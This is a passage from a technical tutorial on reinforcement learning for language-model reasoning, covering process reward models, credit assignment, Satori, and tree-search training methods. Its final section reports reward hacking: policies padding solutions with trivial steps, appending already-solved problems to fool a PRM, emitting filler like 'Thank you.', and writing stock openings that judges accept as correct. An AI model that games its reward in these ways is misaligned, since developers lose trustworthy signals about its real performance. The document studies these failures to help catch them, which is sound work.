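The simplest way to train with a learned reward model is to use its score for the whole answer as Rᵢ, as in RLHF. Even a PRM can be used this way. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had copies of a language model, usually five, debate each problem over several rounds. They favoured transcripts in which a copy made a mistake and corrected it after criticism, and trained a PRM to give higher scores to steps that fit the group's conclusion. They then trained a smaller model by GRPO, combining the PRM's step scores into one number per answer. This loses the main benefit of a PRM, because a good step in a bad answer still gets a negative advantage.

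Across the distillation methods tested, a single model improved by 4.8% on average and came close to the accuracy of the full debate. Training with a process reward model (PRM) gave the most consistent gains, and the size of the PRM mattered more than the size of the model being trained. PRM training helped both large and small models, on tasks like those in the training data and on unfamiliar ones.

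The developer can use the step scores separately by giving a reward rₜ at the end of each step. Standard reinforcement learning then credits a step with the sum of all the rewards from that step onwards. Summing works for a game where each move wins points, but with PRM scores it favors longer solutions. Suppose a correct two-step solution has scores of 0.9 and 0.9, for a total of 1.8. A wrong solution with six harmless steps at 0.9 and an incorrect one at 0.1 totals 5.5. The model can therefore get about three times the reward for a wrong solution by adding harmless steps, such as restatements of the question.

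*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a nine-step answer in which three planning steps were followed by an incorrect calculation. Summing the scores made the planning steps more likely and the incorrect calculation steps less likely. A model trained this way learned to plan without ever calculating.

Their method, PURE, scores an answer by its worst step, as developers often do when they use a PRM to choose among finished answers. The honest solution now scores 0.9 and the padded one 0.1. If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w gets that score as its return, because the earlier steps led to it. The steps after w get 0 because they don't affect the minimum. In the nine-step example, all the steps became less likely, with the largest drop at the first incorrect step.

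The implementation needs only one change to the rewards, which is to replace each score rᵢ with

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and add up the results as usual. Low scores get most of the weight. With T at 0.1, the setting in the experiments, the two solutions total 0.90 and 0.10, almost exactly their minimums.

This rule suits a PRM that judges whether steps are valid, but it works less well for search traces. If a model writes 6×7=48 and corrects it in the next line, the error still determines the score for the whole answer.

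### Rewarding the change in value

Another way to stop padding is to pay for progress. *Rewarding Progress* scores each step by how much it changes the chance of success under a separate prover policy. If V₀, V₁, …, Vₙ are the true values before the first step and after each later one, the rewards add up to

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀

The intermediate terms cancel. Lines that only restate the question earn no reward, however many there are, because they make no progress. This guarantee is weaker when a network predicts each step's progress directly, as in that paper, because its errors don't have to cancel. If the network overrates each harmless line by 0.05, twenty such lines add 1 point to the total reward.

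*Rewarding Progress* found theoretically that rewards from a well-chosen prover improve exploration in reinforcement learning as well as in search. This is because a policy that never solves a hard problem gets no reward from an answer check, but it can still get credit for a step that makes the prover's task easier.

Wen and colleagues go further and, on some problems, replace the final reward entirely with a critic's estimate. Their method, AC2, cuts an old attempt at a random point and has the policy write several continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each, a fifth of the length allowed for a full attempt. The critic estimates the value at the end of each continuation, so most continuations don't have to reach an answer. Each continuation's advantage is its estimated value minus the group's average.

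The critic is the same network as the policy, prompted to give a value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the policy has solved the problem before, the prompt includes that solution, which makes the estimates more accurate. AC2 uses the critic on a problem only after the critic's recent errors, both overall and on that problem, have fallen below set limits. Until then, the continuations run to the end and get real rewards. After that, the continuations for a quarter of the problems normally still run to the end, so that the developers can keep measuring the critic's error.

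Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on olympiad proof problems. With GRPO, the model peaked at 18.5% on a separate set of proofs after 120 training steps. With AC2, it passed that score after 90 steps, using 2.5 times less compute to generate text, and peaked at 20.6%. Runs that relied on the critic for every problem stopped improving early, as did runs with continuations of 2,000 tokens. These results support using a critic selectively and over long stretches of text, but they are not evidence that critics can score individual lines.

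### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

PRIME combines an answer check with token rewards from an implicit reward model, which keeps training on the policy's new answers. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the policy writes a group of answers to each question, and a token's advantage is the sum of the token rewards from that point on and the answer check's reward for the whole answer. PRIME measures each of these two terms against the other answers in the group, without dividing by the standard deviation.

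Outcome labels seem to be enough for this purpose. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* trained implicit reward models on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, and adding step labels did not further improve how well the models chose answers. Increasing the number of solutions per problem helped more than increasing the number of problems. This suits reinforcement learning, which continually produces new solutions.

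PRIME needs every answer to be either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) relaxes this requirement for agents, which act over many turns and may partly succeed. It trains the implicit reward model on pairs of attempts at the same task, using the Bradley–Terry loss from RLHF, so the only label it needs is which attempt went better. The reference model is the policy from just before the current update.

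In Cheng and colleagues' tests, PRIME scored only slightly higher than models trained with answer checks. A PRIME model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks. SimpleRL-Zoo, which trained the same base model with answer checks in the manner of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 48.0%, and Cheng and colleagues' own answer-check run averaged 48.3%. These models had different training recipes, so differences of less than a point don't show which reward is better.

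### What step rewards add to an answer check

Cheng and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison. They trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, then trained three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems, each with a different reward: answer checks alone, the PRM alone, or the PRM together with answer checks on a random tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on the same five benchmarks.

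| Starting model | Before training (%) | Answer checks (%) | PRM, worst step (%) | PRM plus a tenth of the answer checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Rewards from the PRM worked about as well as checking against known answers, and mixing the two worked best. On MATH-500, runs with a PRM reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the training steps needed without one, not counting the human labour behind the PRM's labels. Runs that summed the step scores collapsed at training step 25, even when the reward included answer checks, and by step 80 their average score had dropped to around 30%, well below the untrained model's.

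The largest gain in the table came almost entirely from one small test. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mixture beat answer checks by 5 points overall, but on AMC23 it raised the score from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averaged 46.0% and answer checks averaged 45.3%. The result is more convincing for the other two models, where the mixture still leads by about 3.5 points without AMC23.

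The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, which overstates how well the PRM works on its own. Around step 270, the policy trained with only the PRM began to write irrelevant lines such as "Thank you." instead of solutions. The PRM scored these highly because it scores each step without information about whether anything follows. The run that combined the PRM with a tenth of the answer checks stayed stable. But when the researchers doubled the PRM's weight in such a mixture, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first long, repetitive answers that the answer check marked as correct.

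A poorly chosen baseline can also cause problems. Cheng and colleagues first compared each step with the average step reward of the other answers. This penalised answers with many steps, so the model learned to put everything into a single very long step. Dividing by the maximum length in tokens instead removed the bias. The choice of algorithm mattered less. GRPO, RLOO, a version of PPO's estimator with a critic, and a simpler method called REINFORCE++ performed similarly up to training step 150. REINFORCE++ became unstable later, and the critic added about 30% to the time for each pass through the networks.

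Gan and colleagues used step scores only when every sampled answer had failed, and gained 2.4 points on average over GRPO with answer checks alone. The entire gain came from AIME, the hardest of the six benchmarks, where the score rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. On the other five, GRPO averaged 70.9% and their method 70.7%. One would hope for gains on the hardest benchmark, since the PRM contributes only on problems that the policy can't yet solve, but the evidence for the method therefore comes from a single benchmark.

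Whether the PRM helped depended on its quality. When Gan and colleagues trained their PRM on step labels alone, the policy averaged 59.8%, and with outcome labels alone it averaged 61.6%, both worse than using no PRM. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should therefore evaluate PRMs by their effect on the policy. Its method trains a PRM to rank steps against each other, so that the PRM depends less on the precision of each label.

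### Satori: training one model to search

*Satori* (Shen, Zeng et al., 2025) combined imitation, a learned reward and an answer check to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to search within a single answer. The model can begin a step with one of three special markers. The first means to continue the current reasoning, which is all an ordinary chain of thought does. The second means to stop and check that reasoning, and the third means to try a different approach.

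A base model has not learned what the markers mean, so the first stage teaches them by imitation. One language model wrote solutions, some right and some wrong. A second, which had access to the correct solution, either confirmed a step or pointed out the first mistake and suggested an alternative. The first model continued from there, and a reward model picked the best traces. About 10,000 traces were enough for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to learn the format.

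The second stage was PPO with restarts. For each problem, Shen and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect attempt by the imitation-trained model, removed a random number of steps from the end of each, and added the marker for checking. New attempts started from these partial solutions as well as from the bare problem. In the puzzle, the model might start from "6×7=42" followed by the marker, and its task would be to notice the dead end and go back. The reward was

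r = answer check + σ(outcome reward model score) + bonus

The answer check gives 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The outcome reward model, trained on pairs of correct and incorrect attempts, adds a score between 0 and 1, so that failed attempts still receive different rewards when correct ones are rare. A bonus term adds β if the model started from an incorrect attempt and solved the problem, subtracts β if it started from a correct attempt and failed, and is 0 otherwise. For example, with β = 0.5, if the model starts from an incorrect attempt, solves the problem and gets a reward model score of 0.9, the total reward is 0 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. If it starts from a correct attempt, fails and gets a score of 0.3, the total is −1 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −1.2.

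The restarts also make the bonus harder to exploit. If the model got a bonus whenever it corrected itself, it could learn to make mistakes and then correct them. Here the mistakes come from stored attempts, so the model can't get a larger bonus by adding its own.

The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on the trained policy's answers and ran reinforcement learning again. This second round is meant to help a policy that has settled into a mediocre strategy. In the table, the ordinary chain-of-thought version was trained with the same amounts of imitation and reinforcement learning, but its training examples used only the marker for continuing. The imitation-only version was trained on 300,000 traces without reinforcement learning.

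| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, for comparison | 95.2 | 83.6 | 41.6 | 62.5 | 16.7 | 59.9 |
| Imitation only | 92.3 | 78.2 | 40.9 | 65.0 | 16.7 | 58.6 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 93.1 | 84.4 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 58.0 |
| Satori | 93.2 | 85.6 | 46.6 | 67.5 | 20.0 | 62.6 |
| Satori, second round | 93.9 | 83.6 | 48.5 | 72.5 | 23.3 | 64.4 |

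Both the search markers and reinforcement learning seem to matter. The gaps on AMC and AIME are only a few problems each, so the 3.9-point lead over ordinary chain of thought on OlympiadBench is better evidence. None of these comparisons tests the restarts, the bonus and the outcome reward model separately, so it is unclear which of them produced the gains.

Reinforcement learning made the model better at revising its answers after checking them. After imitation alone, only 20.6% of its changes on MATH-500 turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the other 79.4% did the reverse. Imitation had taught the model to write as though it were checking its work, but the checking made its answers worse. After reinforcement learning, 61.0% of the changes were improvements. The share of improvements also rose on science questions from outside the training data, from 40.8% to 53.5%.

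The model's answers got shorter during the first 200 steps of reinforcement learning, apparently because checking did not yet help enough to justify the added length. They then got longer as the model learned to use checking. The trained model wrote more on harder problems. Training only on mathematics also raised scores in other areas. On a test of logical reasoning about board games, Satori scored 61.8% and the imitation-only version scored 50.5%.

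### Choosing a configuration

GRPO with an answer check is the sensible starting point when correct answers are known, because it requires the fewest resources and other methods often beat it by only a few points. Before adding a PRM, a developer can count how many groups of answers contain no correct answers. If there are few, step scores can add little. If there are many, the developer can use a short trial run to test whether the PRM helps the policy, since the PRM's benchmark accuracy doesn't show this.

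| Situation | Reward | How to assign credit |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers, and the policy sometimes succeeds | Answer check | GRPO or RLOO, one advantage per answer |
| Known answers, but whole groups often fail | Answer check, with a strong PRM on the failed groups or restarts from partial solutions | Step scores only where the answer check gives no signal |
| Known answers for a small share of problems | PRM on every problem, answer checks wherever possible | Worst step, never the sum |
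| Right-or-wrong results but no step labels | Answer check plus an implicit reward model that trains alongside the policy | Token rewards added to the outcome reward |
| Agents whose attempts can partly succeed | Implicit reward model trained on pairs of attempts | Step rewards together with the final score |
| Very long answers with a reliable final grade | Final grade at first, then a critic on problems where its error is small | Change in value over thousands of tokens |
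| A model that rarely checks its work | Answer check plus a bonus for rescuing stored mistakes | Brief imitation, then PPO with restarts |

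## Using tree search inside the reinforcement learning loop

GRPO gets no training signal from a question when every sampled answer fails, and otherwise it gives all the tokens in an answer the same advantage. To address both problems, several newer methods build a tree of partial solutions during training. This lets the program make extra attempts from promising partial solutions and compare steps that start from the same point.

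Suppose a solution has three stages, and the policy gets each one right one time in ten. A complete attempt succeeds once in 1,000 tries. If the search could identify each correct stage, it would need about ten tries per stage, or 30 in total, each covering only one stage. If it can't, branching doesn't make any single answer more likely to be correct, because each branch is still an ordinary sample from the policy. Each answer just takes less computation to generate, because branches share their early steps.

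### Comparing sibling branches

Early work turned trees into preference data. Xie and colleagues (2024) used Monte Carlo tree search to find pairs of steps from the same position, one better than the other, and trained the policy on the pairs with DPO. If a⁺ is the better step from position s and a⁻ the worse one, the loss is

−log σ(β log [π(a⁺ | s)/π_ref(a⁺ | s)] − β log [π(a⁻ | s)/π_ref(a⁻ | s)])

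A preference pair records which step is better but not by how much. The pairs also become outdated during training, as the policy moves away from the one that generated the tree.

*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds new trees for every update. The policy first generates six complete answers to a question. It then generates two new endings from each of the two tokens in each answer to which it had assigned the lowest probability. Common branching points include "Since", "But" and "wait". This gives 6 + 24 = 30 answers. If the branching points fall halfway through on average, the 24 endings require generating as many tokens as 12 full answers, so the whole tree requires about as many as 18.

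On 500 olympiad-level problems, the tree contained at least one correct answer 56.9% of the time. Sampling 16 independent answers produced at least one correct answer 52.4% of the time and used 11% fewer tokens. Branching the tree at random points gave 54.8%.

The value V(s) of a step is the share of correct answers among those that pass through it. If n answers pass through the step, its reward is

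R(s) = [(V(s) − V(root)) + (V(s) − V(parent))] / √n

The first difference compares the step with all the answers to the question, and the second with the position just before it. Dividing by √n reduces the weight of shared steps, which would otherwise count once for every answer that contains them.

Suppose the tree for the puzzle has eight answers, three of them correct, so V(root) is 0.375.

| Step | Correct answers | V | Compared with root | Compared with parent | Reward |
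|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×7=42 | 0 of 4 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.38 |
| 7−5=2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.375 | +0.375 | +0.38 |
| 7−5=2, then 2+2=4 | 3 of 3 | 1 | +0.625 | +0.25 | +0.51 |
| 7−5=2, then 2−2=0 | 0 of 1 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.75 | −1.13 |

GRPO would penalise the good first step, 7−5=2, in the answer that went wrong at 2−2=0. With the tree, that step keeps its positive reward and the mistake gets the penalty. The step rewards come entirely from the answer check, so there is no PRM to train, but they are noisy. A value of 0.5 estimated from three answers is typically off by about 0.29. *TreeRPO* (2025) also averages final rewards back up the tree, but it compares steps in small groups, in the style of GRPO.

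*TreeRL* raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on six mathematics and programming benchmarks to 44.5%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary training on 16 independent answers per question. The advantage was 2.1 and 1.3 points for two other models. But *TreeRL* trained on 30 answers per question from its search tree. When Hou and colleagues used only 16 of them, the score dropped to 41.3%, slightly below the baseline. So most of the benefit seems to have come from getting more training examples from roughly the same number of generated tokens. Generation also took about twice as long, because current software is not optimised for trees.

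### DeepSearch, step by step

*DeepSearch* reserves its search for problems that the policy rarely solves. The policy tries each problem four times, and the program keeps those with a success rate below a threshold, typically 25%, which means all four attempts failed. After each phase of training, the program repeats the test and drops the problems that the policy can now solve.

Instead of working down from the root in every simulation, *DeepSearch* compares all the positions in the tree that it has not yet extended, and picks the one with the highest

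F(s) = λ₁ tanh(Q_parent(s)) + λ₂H(s) + λ₃√(d/d_max)

Q_parent is the average score of the position before s, and tanh maps it to between −1 and 1. H is the policy's uncertainty, d is the depth of s, and d_max is the maximum depth. In the default settings λ₁ is 0.4, λ₂ is 0 and λ₃ is 0.01, so the choice depends mostly on the previous position's average score. The policy then writes several candidates for the next chunk of text and continues until it reaches an answer or the depth limit. The older UCT rule still chooses among siblings.

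On 1,200 very hard problems, choosing positions this way raised the average reward from −0.82 to −0.65. A correct path scores 1 and any other path −1, so the success rate rose from 9% to about 18%. Search time fell only slightly, from 20 minutes per tree to 18.

When the search finds a correct answer, the program passes its score of 1 back along the path. When every answer in a round is wrong, it passes −1 back along the path on which the policy was most confident. Confidence here means low average entropy, which occurs when the policy concentrates its probability on few possible next tokens. The reasoning is that confident mistakes tend to be systematic, so correcting them should help more. The finished model averaged 62.95% on six mathematics benchmarks with this rule, compared with 62.09% when the program picked a wrong path at random and 61.90% when it picked the least confident one.

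For a path of l steps that ends with score z, step i receives

z × max(i/l, 0.1)

Later steps therefore get more of the credit or blame. The program normally adds this amount to the step's existing score, but a success replaces a negative score, and a failure leaves a positive score unchanged.

Suppose the first round on the puzzle finds no solution, and the most confident wrong path is 7−5=2, 2−2=0, 0×6=0. The three steps get −⅓, −⅔ and −1. The next round finds 7−5=2, 2+2=4, 4×6=24. The score of 7−5=2 changes from −⅓ to +⅓, and 2+2=4 gets +⅔. Later failures that begin with 7−5=2 can't lower its score. These scores are a heuristic, not estimates of the chance of success. A lucky success distorts them just as it does *Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels.

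If the search solves a problem but the policy still fails on it after training, the program stores the correct solution. The next time the problem comes up, it skips the search and trains the policy on the stored solution and new attempts by the current policy. It also discards wrong answers that contain garbled text or endless repetition, because training on them often makes the policy collapse.

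Before the update, the program applies tanh to the scores of intermediate steps to keep them between −1 and 1. Call the result q̂(s), and let μ be the average final reward in the tree. Every token in step s then has the advantage Â(s) = q̂(s) − μ, and training maximises

E[(1/|s|) Σₖ min(ρₖ Â(s), clip(ρₖ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) Â(s))]

where |s| is the number of tokens in the step and ρₖ is the same probability ratio as in PPO. This is GRPO's clipped objective with an advantage for each step, separate upper and lower limits on the ratio, and no KL penalty. In the example there is one correct and one wrong answer, so μ is 0. The advantages are +0.32 for 7−5=2, +0.58 for 2+2=4 and −0.58 for 2−2=0, while the final steps get +1 and −1.

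The experiments started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained with 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The baseline continued ordinary training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Further training | GPU hours | Average on six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70 |
| Ordinary, 325 steps | 326 | 61.78 |
| Ordinary with a KL penalty, 785 steps | 789 | 62.08 |
| Ordinary with a KL penalty, 1,875 steps | 1,883 | 62.02 |
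| *DeepSearch*, 50 steps | 330 | 62.95 |

With almost equal computation, *DeepSearch* gained 1.25 points, compared with 0.08 for ordinary training. The gain is small, but ordinary training had nearly stopped improving the model, and almost six times as much of it still produced a smaller gain. The paper also claims to use 72 times fewer GPU hours than the starting model's training, which took about 24,000. That comparison is misleading because *DeepSearch* starts from the model that training produced. These runs don't show whether searching from the beginning would have been worthwhile.

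Adding tree search in its simplest form lowered the model's average to 60.27%. The new rule for passing back scores raised it to 61.38%, and giving each step its own score raised it to 61.85%. Subtracting the average reward brought it to 62.32%, and the new way of choosing positions accounted for the rest of the gain.

### Correcting for the shape of the tree

If a tree search writes three endings to one beginning and the policy is trained on every step equally, the endings count three times as much as they would in ordinary sampling. In *OPTS-TTPO*, Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) correct this by splitting each step's weight equally among the branches that follow it, so each ending has a weight of ⅓. They proved that the weighted tree gives the same update on average as independent attempts, provided the program decides where to branch before it sees what follows.

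They checked this on Qwen3-1.7B by comparing updates from trees with a reference computed from many independent attempts. As the number of extra endings increased to 15, the relative bias grew from 0.125 to 0.488 without weights but stayed near 0.125 with them.

A useful search chooses where to branch based on how earlier attempts turned out. *OPTS-TTPO* uses a critic to estimate where a second try would help most. If a position has value V(s) and the recorded attempt from there earned G, the expected gain from trying again is V(s) − G. For example, if the position after 7−5=2 has a value of 0.6 and the attempt from there failed, earning 0, another try has an expected gain of 0.6. After 6×7=42, the value is 0, so the expected gain is also 0.

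Choosing this way breaks the condition of the proof. The method also scores a beginning by the best ending found so far, so if one ending in four succeeds, the beginning counts as a success even though its average is 0.25. Lu and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting bias and accept it to find more of the rare correct answers. With the same number of rollouts, their method beat PPO on all four Qwen3 models. Average accuracy rose by 0.72 to 2.32 points, and the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 rose by 0.44 to 2.33 points. The trained policies did not use search in these tests.

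*Tree-OPO* (Huang, Nguyen and Zimmer, 2025) takes the tree from a teacher model's search and has the policy continue from partial solutions of different lengths. This resembles the restarts in *Satori* and makes hard problems easier to train on, but the attempts are no longer comparable because they start from different points. A policy that starts from "7−5=2, 2+2=4" will nearly always succeed, and GRPO would give it credit for the teacher's steps. *Tree-OPO* therefore adjusts each attempt's advantage for its starting point, under constraints that keep the advantages consistent with the order of the tree. This reduced the noise in the updates and gave better final accuracy on mathematics than standard GRPO.

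The most recent variant, *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), turns each branch's credit into a target probability. Updates shrink to zero as the policy approaches that target, whereas an ordinary advantage keeps pushing the policy in the same direction for as long as the batch is in use. Training on a tree therefore becomes closer to distillation.

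### The AlphaZero recipe on a small scale

These methods borrow parts of AlphaZero. *Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO* (Ayush Tambde, 2026) tests a method closer to full AlphaZero on one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Monte Carlo tree search finds strong solutions, PPO trains the policy on them, and a value network that improves during training guides the next searches. Tambde was partly responding to DeepSeek's failure with tree search. He cites the blogger Finbarr Timbers, who attributes that failure to DeepSeek's use of UCT instead of PUCT.

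Each node is a full reasoning step, because branching at every token would waste computation on interchangeable words such as "but" and "however". Several searches share one tree, and a temporary penalty on paths already in use makes them explore different paths.

Tambde began with GSM8K, where search made little difference compared with GRPO, and switched to Countdown puzzles with four numbers. A reward of 1 or 0 made training unstable, so the training reward measured how close the answer came. For target t and answer p it was

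1 − 2 × min(|t − p|/t, 1)

This gives near misses high rewards. In the Game of 24, the dead end (42+5)÷2 = 23.5 would earn 0.96, although the final test counted only exact answers.

According to a Korean-language summary of the post, the trained model solved 11.3% of puzzles without search, averaged over 16 attempts per puzzle. The untrained model solved 3.1%, best-of-N reached 7.7%, and CISPO, a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO, reached 8.4%.

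One objection, which Tambde raised in the post, is that search used more computation. Tambde clarified in an online discussion that the extra computation goes into producing each training example. The finished model runs without search, so it needs no more computation to use than the others. But a developer could have spent the same training computation on more samples or more steps of CISPO, so the extra computation might account for some or all of the 2.9-point lead. The result shows that the full loop can work on a small language model, but not whether it is an efficient way to train one. *DeepSearch*'s comparison at equal GPU hours is better evidence on efficiency.

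Feng and colleagues had found the same contrast between GSM8K and the Game of 24, where an early mistake is harder to recover from.

### When a tree is worth its cost

A tree adds little if the policy already solves a problem in some of its attempts. *TreeAdv* (2026) compared training with trees to ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-8B-Base, using 16 answers per question for both. The average score over ten benchmarks was 31.67% with trees and 31.00% without, although the tree-trained model's answers were 12% shorter. The tree-trained model scored higher on the hardest olympiad set (10% against 4%) but lower on MATH (85.6% against 88.0%).

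For such problems, branching only at the final answer takes less computation. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* lets the model finish a chain of thought and then samples several final answers from it. A chain of thought that leads to the right answer 80% of the time will look like a failure in one sample out of five. The estimate of its success rate is typically off by 0.4 with one answer and by 0.2 with four. Sampling more chains of thought doesn't reduce this error for any one of them. In the paper's experiments, branching at the end needed about half as much computation as sampling more chains to reach the same accuracy.

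The compute needed also depends on the software. *TreeRL* generated text at half the normal speed. Li, Gu and colleagues designed *TreePO* to compute the shared beginnings of responses only once, and it reached the same accuracy as ordinary training with up to 43% fewer GPU hours.

A full search like *DeepSearch*'s is worth trying on problems where answers can be checked reliably but whole groups of attempts fail, especially if an early choice can ruin the solution and ordinary training has stopped helping. Even then, *DeepSearch*'s searches failed on most of the hardest problems, taking about 18 minutes each. Developers should compare it with ordinary training at equal GPU hours, because methods that use the same number of tokens can differ greatly in GPU time, as they did for *TreeRL*.

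## How models exploit learned rewards and how to catch it

Reinforcement learning and tree search both look for answers with a high reward, so they also find answers that the reward model overrates. Early in training, the reward and the answers' true quality usually rise together. Later, the reward may keep rising while quality levels off and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

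### Why true quality eventually falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in chat models. Asking people to rate every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

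Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data, and a score of 0 is the original policy's average.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1 for best-of-N. The gold score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to 0 when d is 10. At that point the answers are no better than the original policy's, even though the proxy score has kept rising. Best-of-N moves along this curve slowly because its KL divergence is only log N − (N − 1)/N. Picking the best of 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives d ≈ 3.2. Reaching the peak in this example would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can go much further, since each update starts from the policy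 the last one produced. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that value of d.

Larger proxies and more training data both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy of any size was hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random error explains part of the pattern. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, because selecting high scores also selects noise that happens to be positive. With random error alone, true quality would grow more slowly than the proxy's score but never fall. It falls because the reward model also makes systematic errors, which the policy learns to exploit as it moves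 away from the answers that the reward model learned from.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares the two kinds of error on GSM8K, using a model of about 1 billion parameters. Randomly reversing 10% of the answer check's verdicts did not measurably lower accuracy. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so training still pushes the model toward correct answers. When the reward depended only on the answer's format, 97% of answers had the right format, but accuracy reached only 26.0% and 22.5% in two runs, compared with 44.4% under the exact check.

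The 2022 curves left open how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the gain in true quality can be at most roughly

σ √(2 min(K, log M))

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and σ is the spread of true quality. (This leaves out a factor for how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others.) Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy. Data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by 41%. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion fitted the formula closely.

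### The same effect in reasoning models

A policy trained against a PRM can earn a high score while getting almost every answer wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on AIME problems with a PRM's score as the reward. The score rose above 0.9 out of 1, while fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. The researchers attribute 43% of the increase to stylistic shortcuts. Superficial style changes to fixed solutions had moved the PRMs' scores by less than 0.1, so tests of that kind would not have predicted how much a policy could gain from style by training against the score.

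The decline can also be small and hard to notice. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained policies to write explanations for 150 steps under deliberately weakened verifiers, while an exact verifier scored every attempt. With one weakened verifier, its own score reached 0.940 on held-out examples, but the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Explanations became slightly shorter, from 65 to 57 words in one run, so a check on length would have missed the problem. However, the number of items each explanation cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5.

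*Better Call Reward* (2026) found that accuracy fell while the reward rose within the first tenth of a training run on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. The policy was learning to avoid giving a definite answer. The share of responses in the required answer format fell almost in parallel with accuracy across the 16 tasks, and developers can measure this share without knowing the correct answers. The accuracy figures come from only 84 questions, but a drop of 14 correct answers is large for 30 steps.

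### Padding and repetition that please a PRM

*ScalePRM* (2025) documents three ways in which policies exploited a generative PRM. One reward combined the share of steps that the PRM marked correct with its verdict on the whole solution:

0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 or 0. A wrong solution with three good steps and one bad one earns 0.4 × ¾ = 0.30. If the policy splits the good steps into nineteen trivial ones, the same wrong solution earns 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38. Policies learned to do this, and the visible sign was a growing number of steps per solution.

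When a different formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into a single step. Cheng and colleagues had seen the same behavior with a badly chosen baseline.

In the third exploit, the policy ended its answer with an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM assessed that problem instead and gave it the maximum score, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Rewarding only responses with exactly one final answer and nothing after it prevented this.

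Repetition is hard to penalise. In Cheng and colleagues' run that collapsed into repetitive answers, none of the answers marked correct was highly repetitive until just before the collapse. The researchers tried withholding the reward from highly repetitive answers, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their measure didn't detect.

Reward models can also exploit the rewards they are trained on. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a judge model received a process reward when its critiques resembled human ones, and it learned to repeat the same critique. Its outputs became very long, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

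### Stock phrases that a judge accepts

A judge model can fail even when it is given the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct only had to compare each of the policy's responses with a reference answer. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step," which the judge accepted. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence rose sharply.

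The researchers then gave ten empty responses of this kind to a range of judges. The table shows how often each judge marked them correct on a set of general questions.

| Judge | ":" (%) | "Thought process:" (%) | Average of ten responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.2 | 67.0 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.2 | 73.0 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 |
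| OpenAI o1 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
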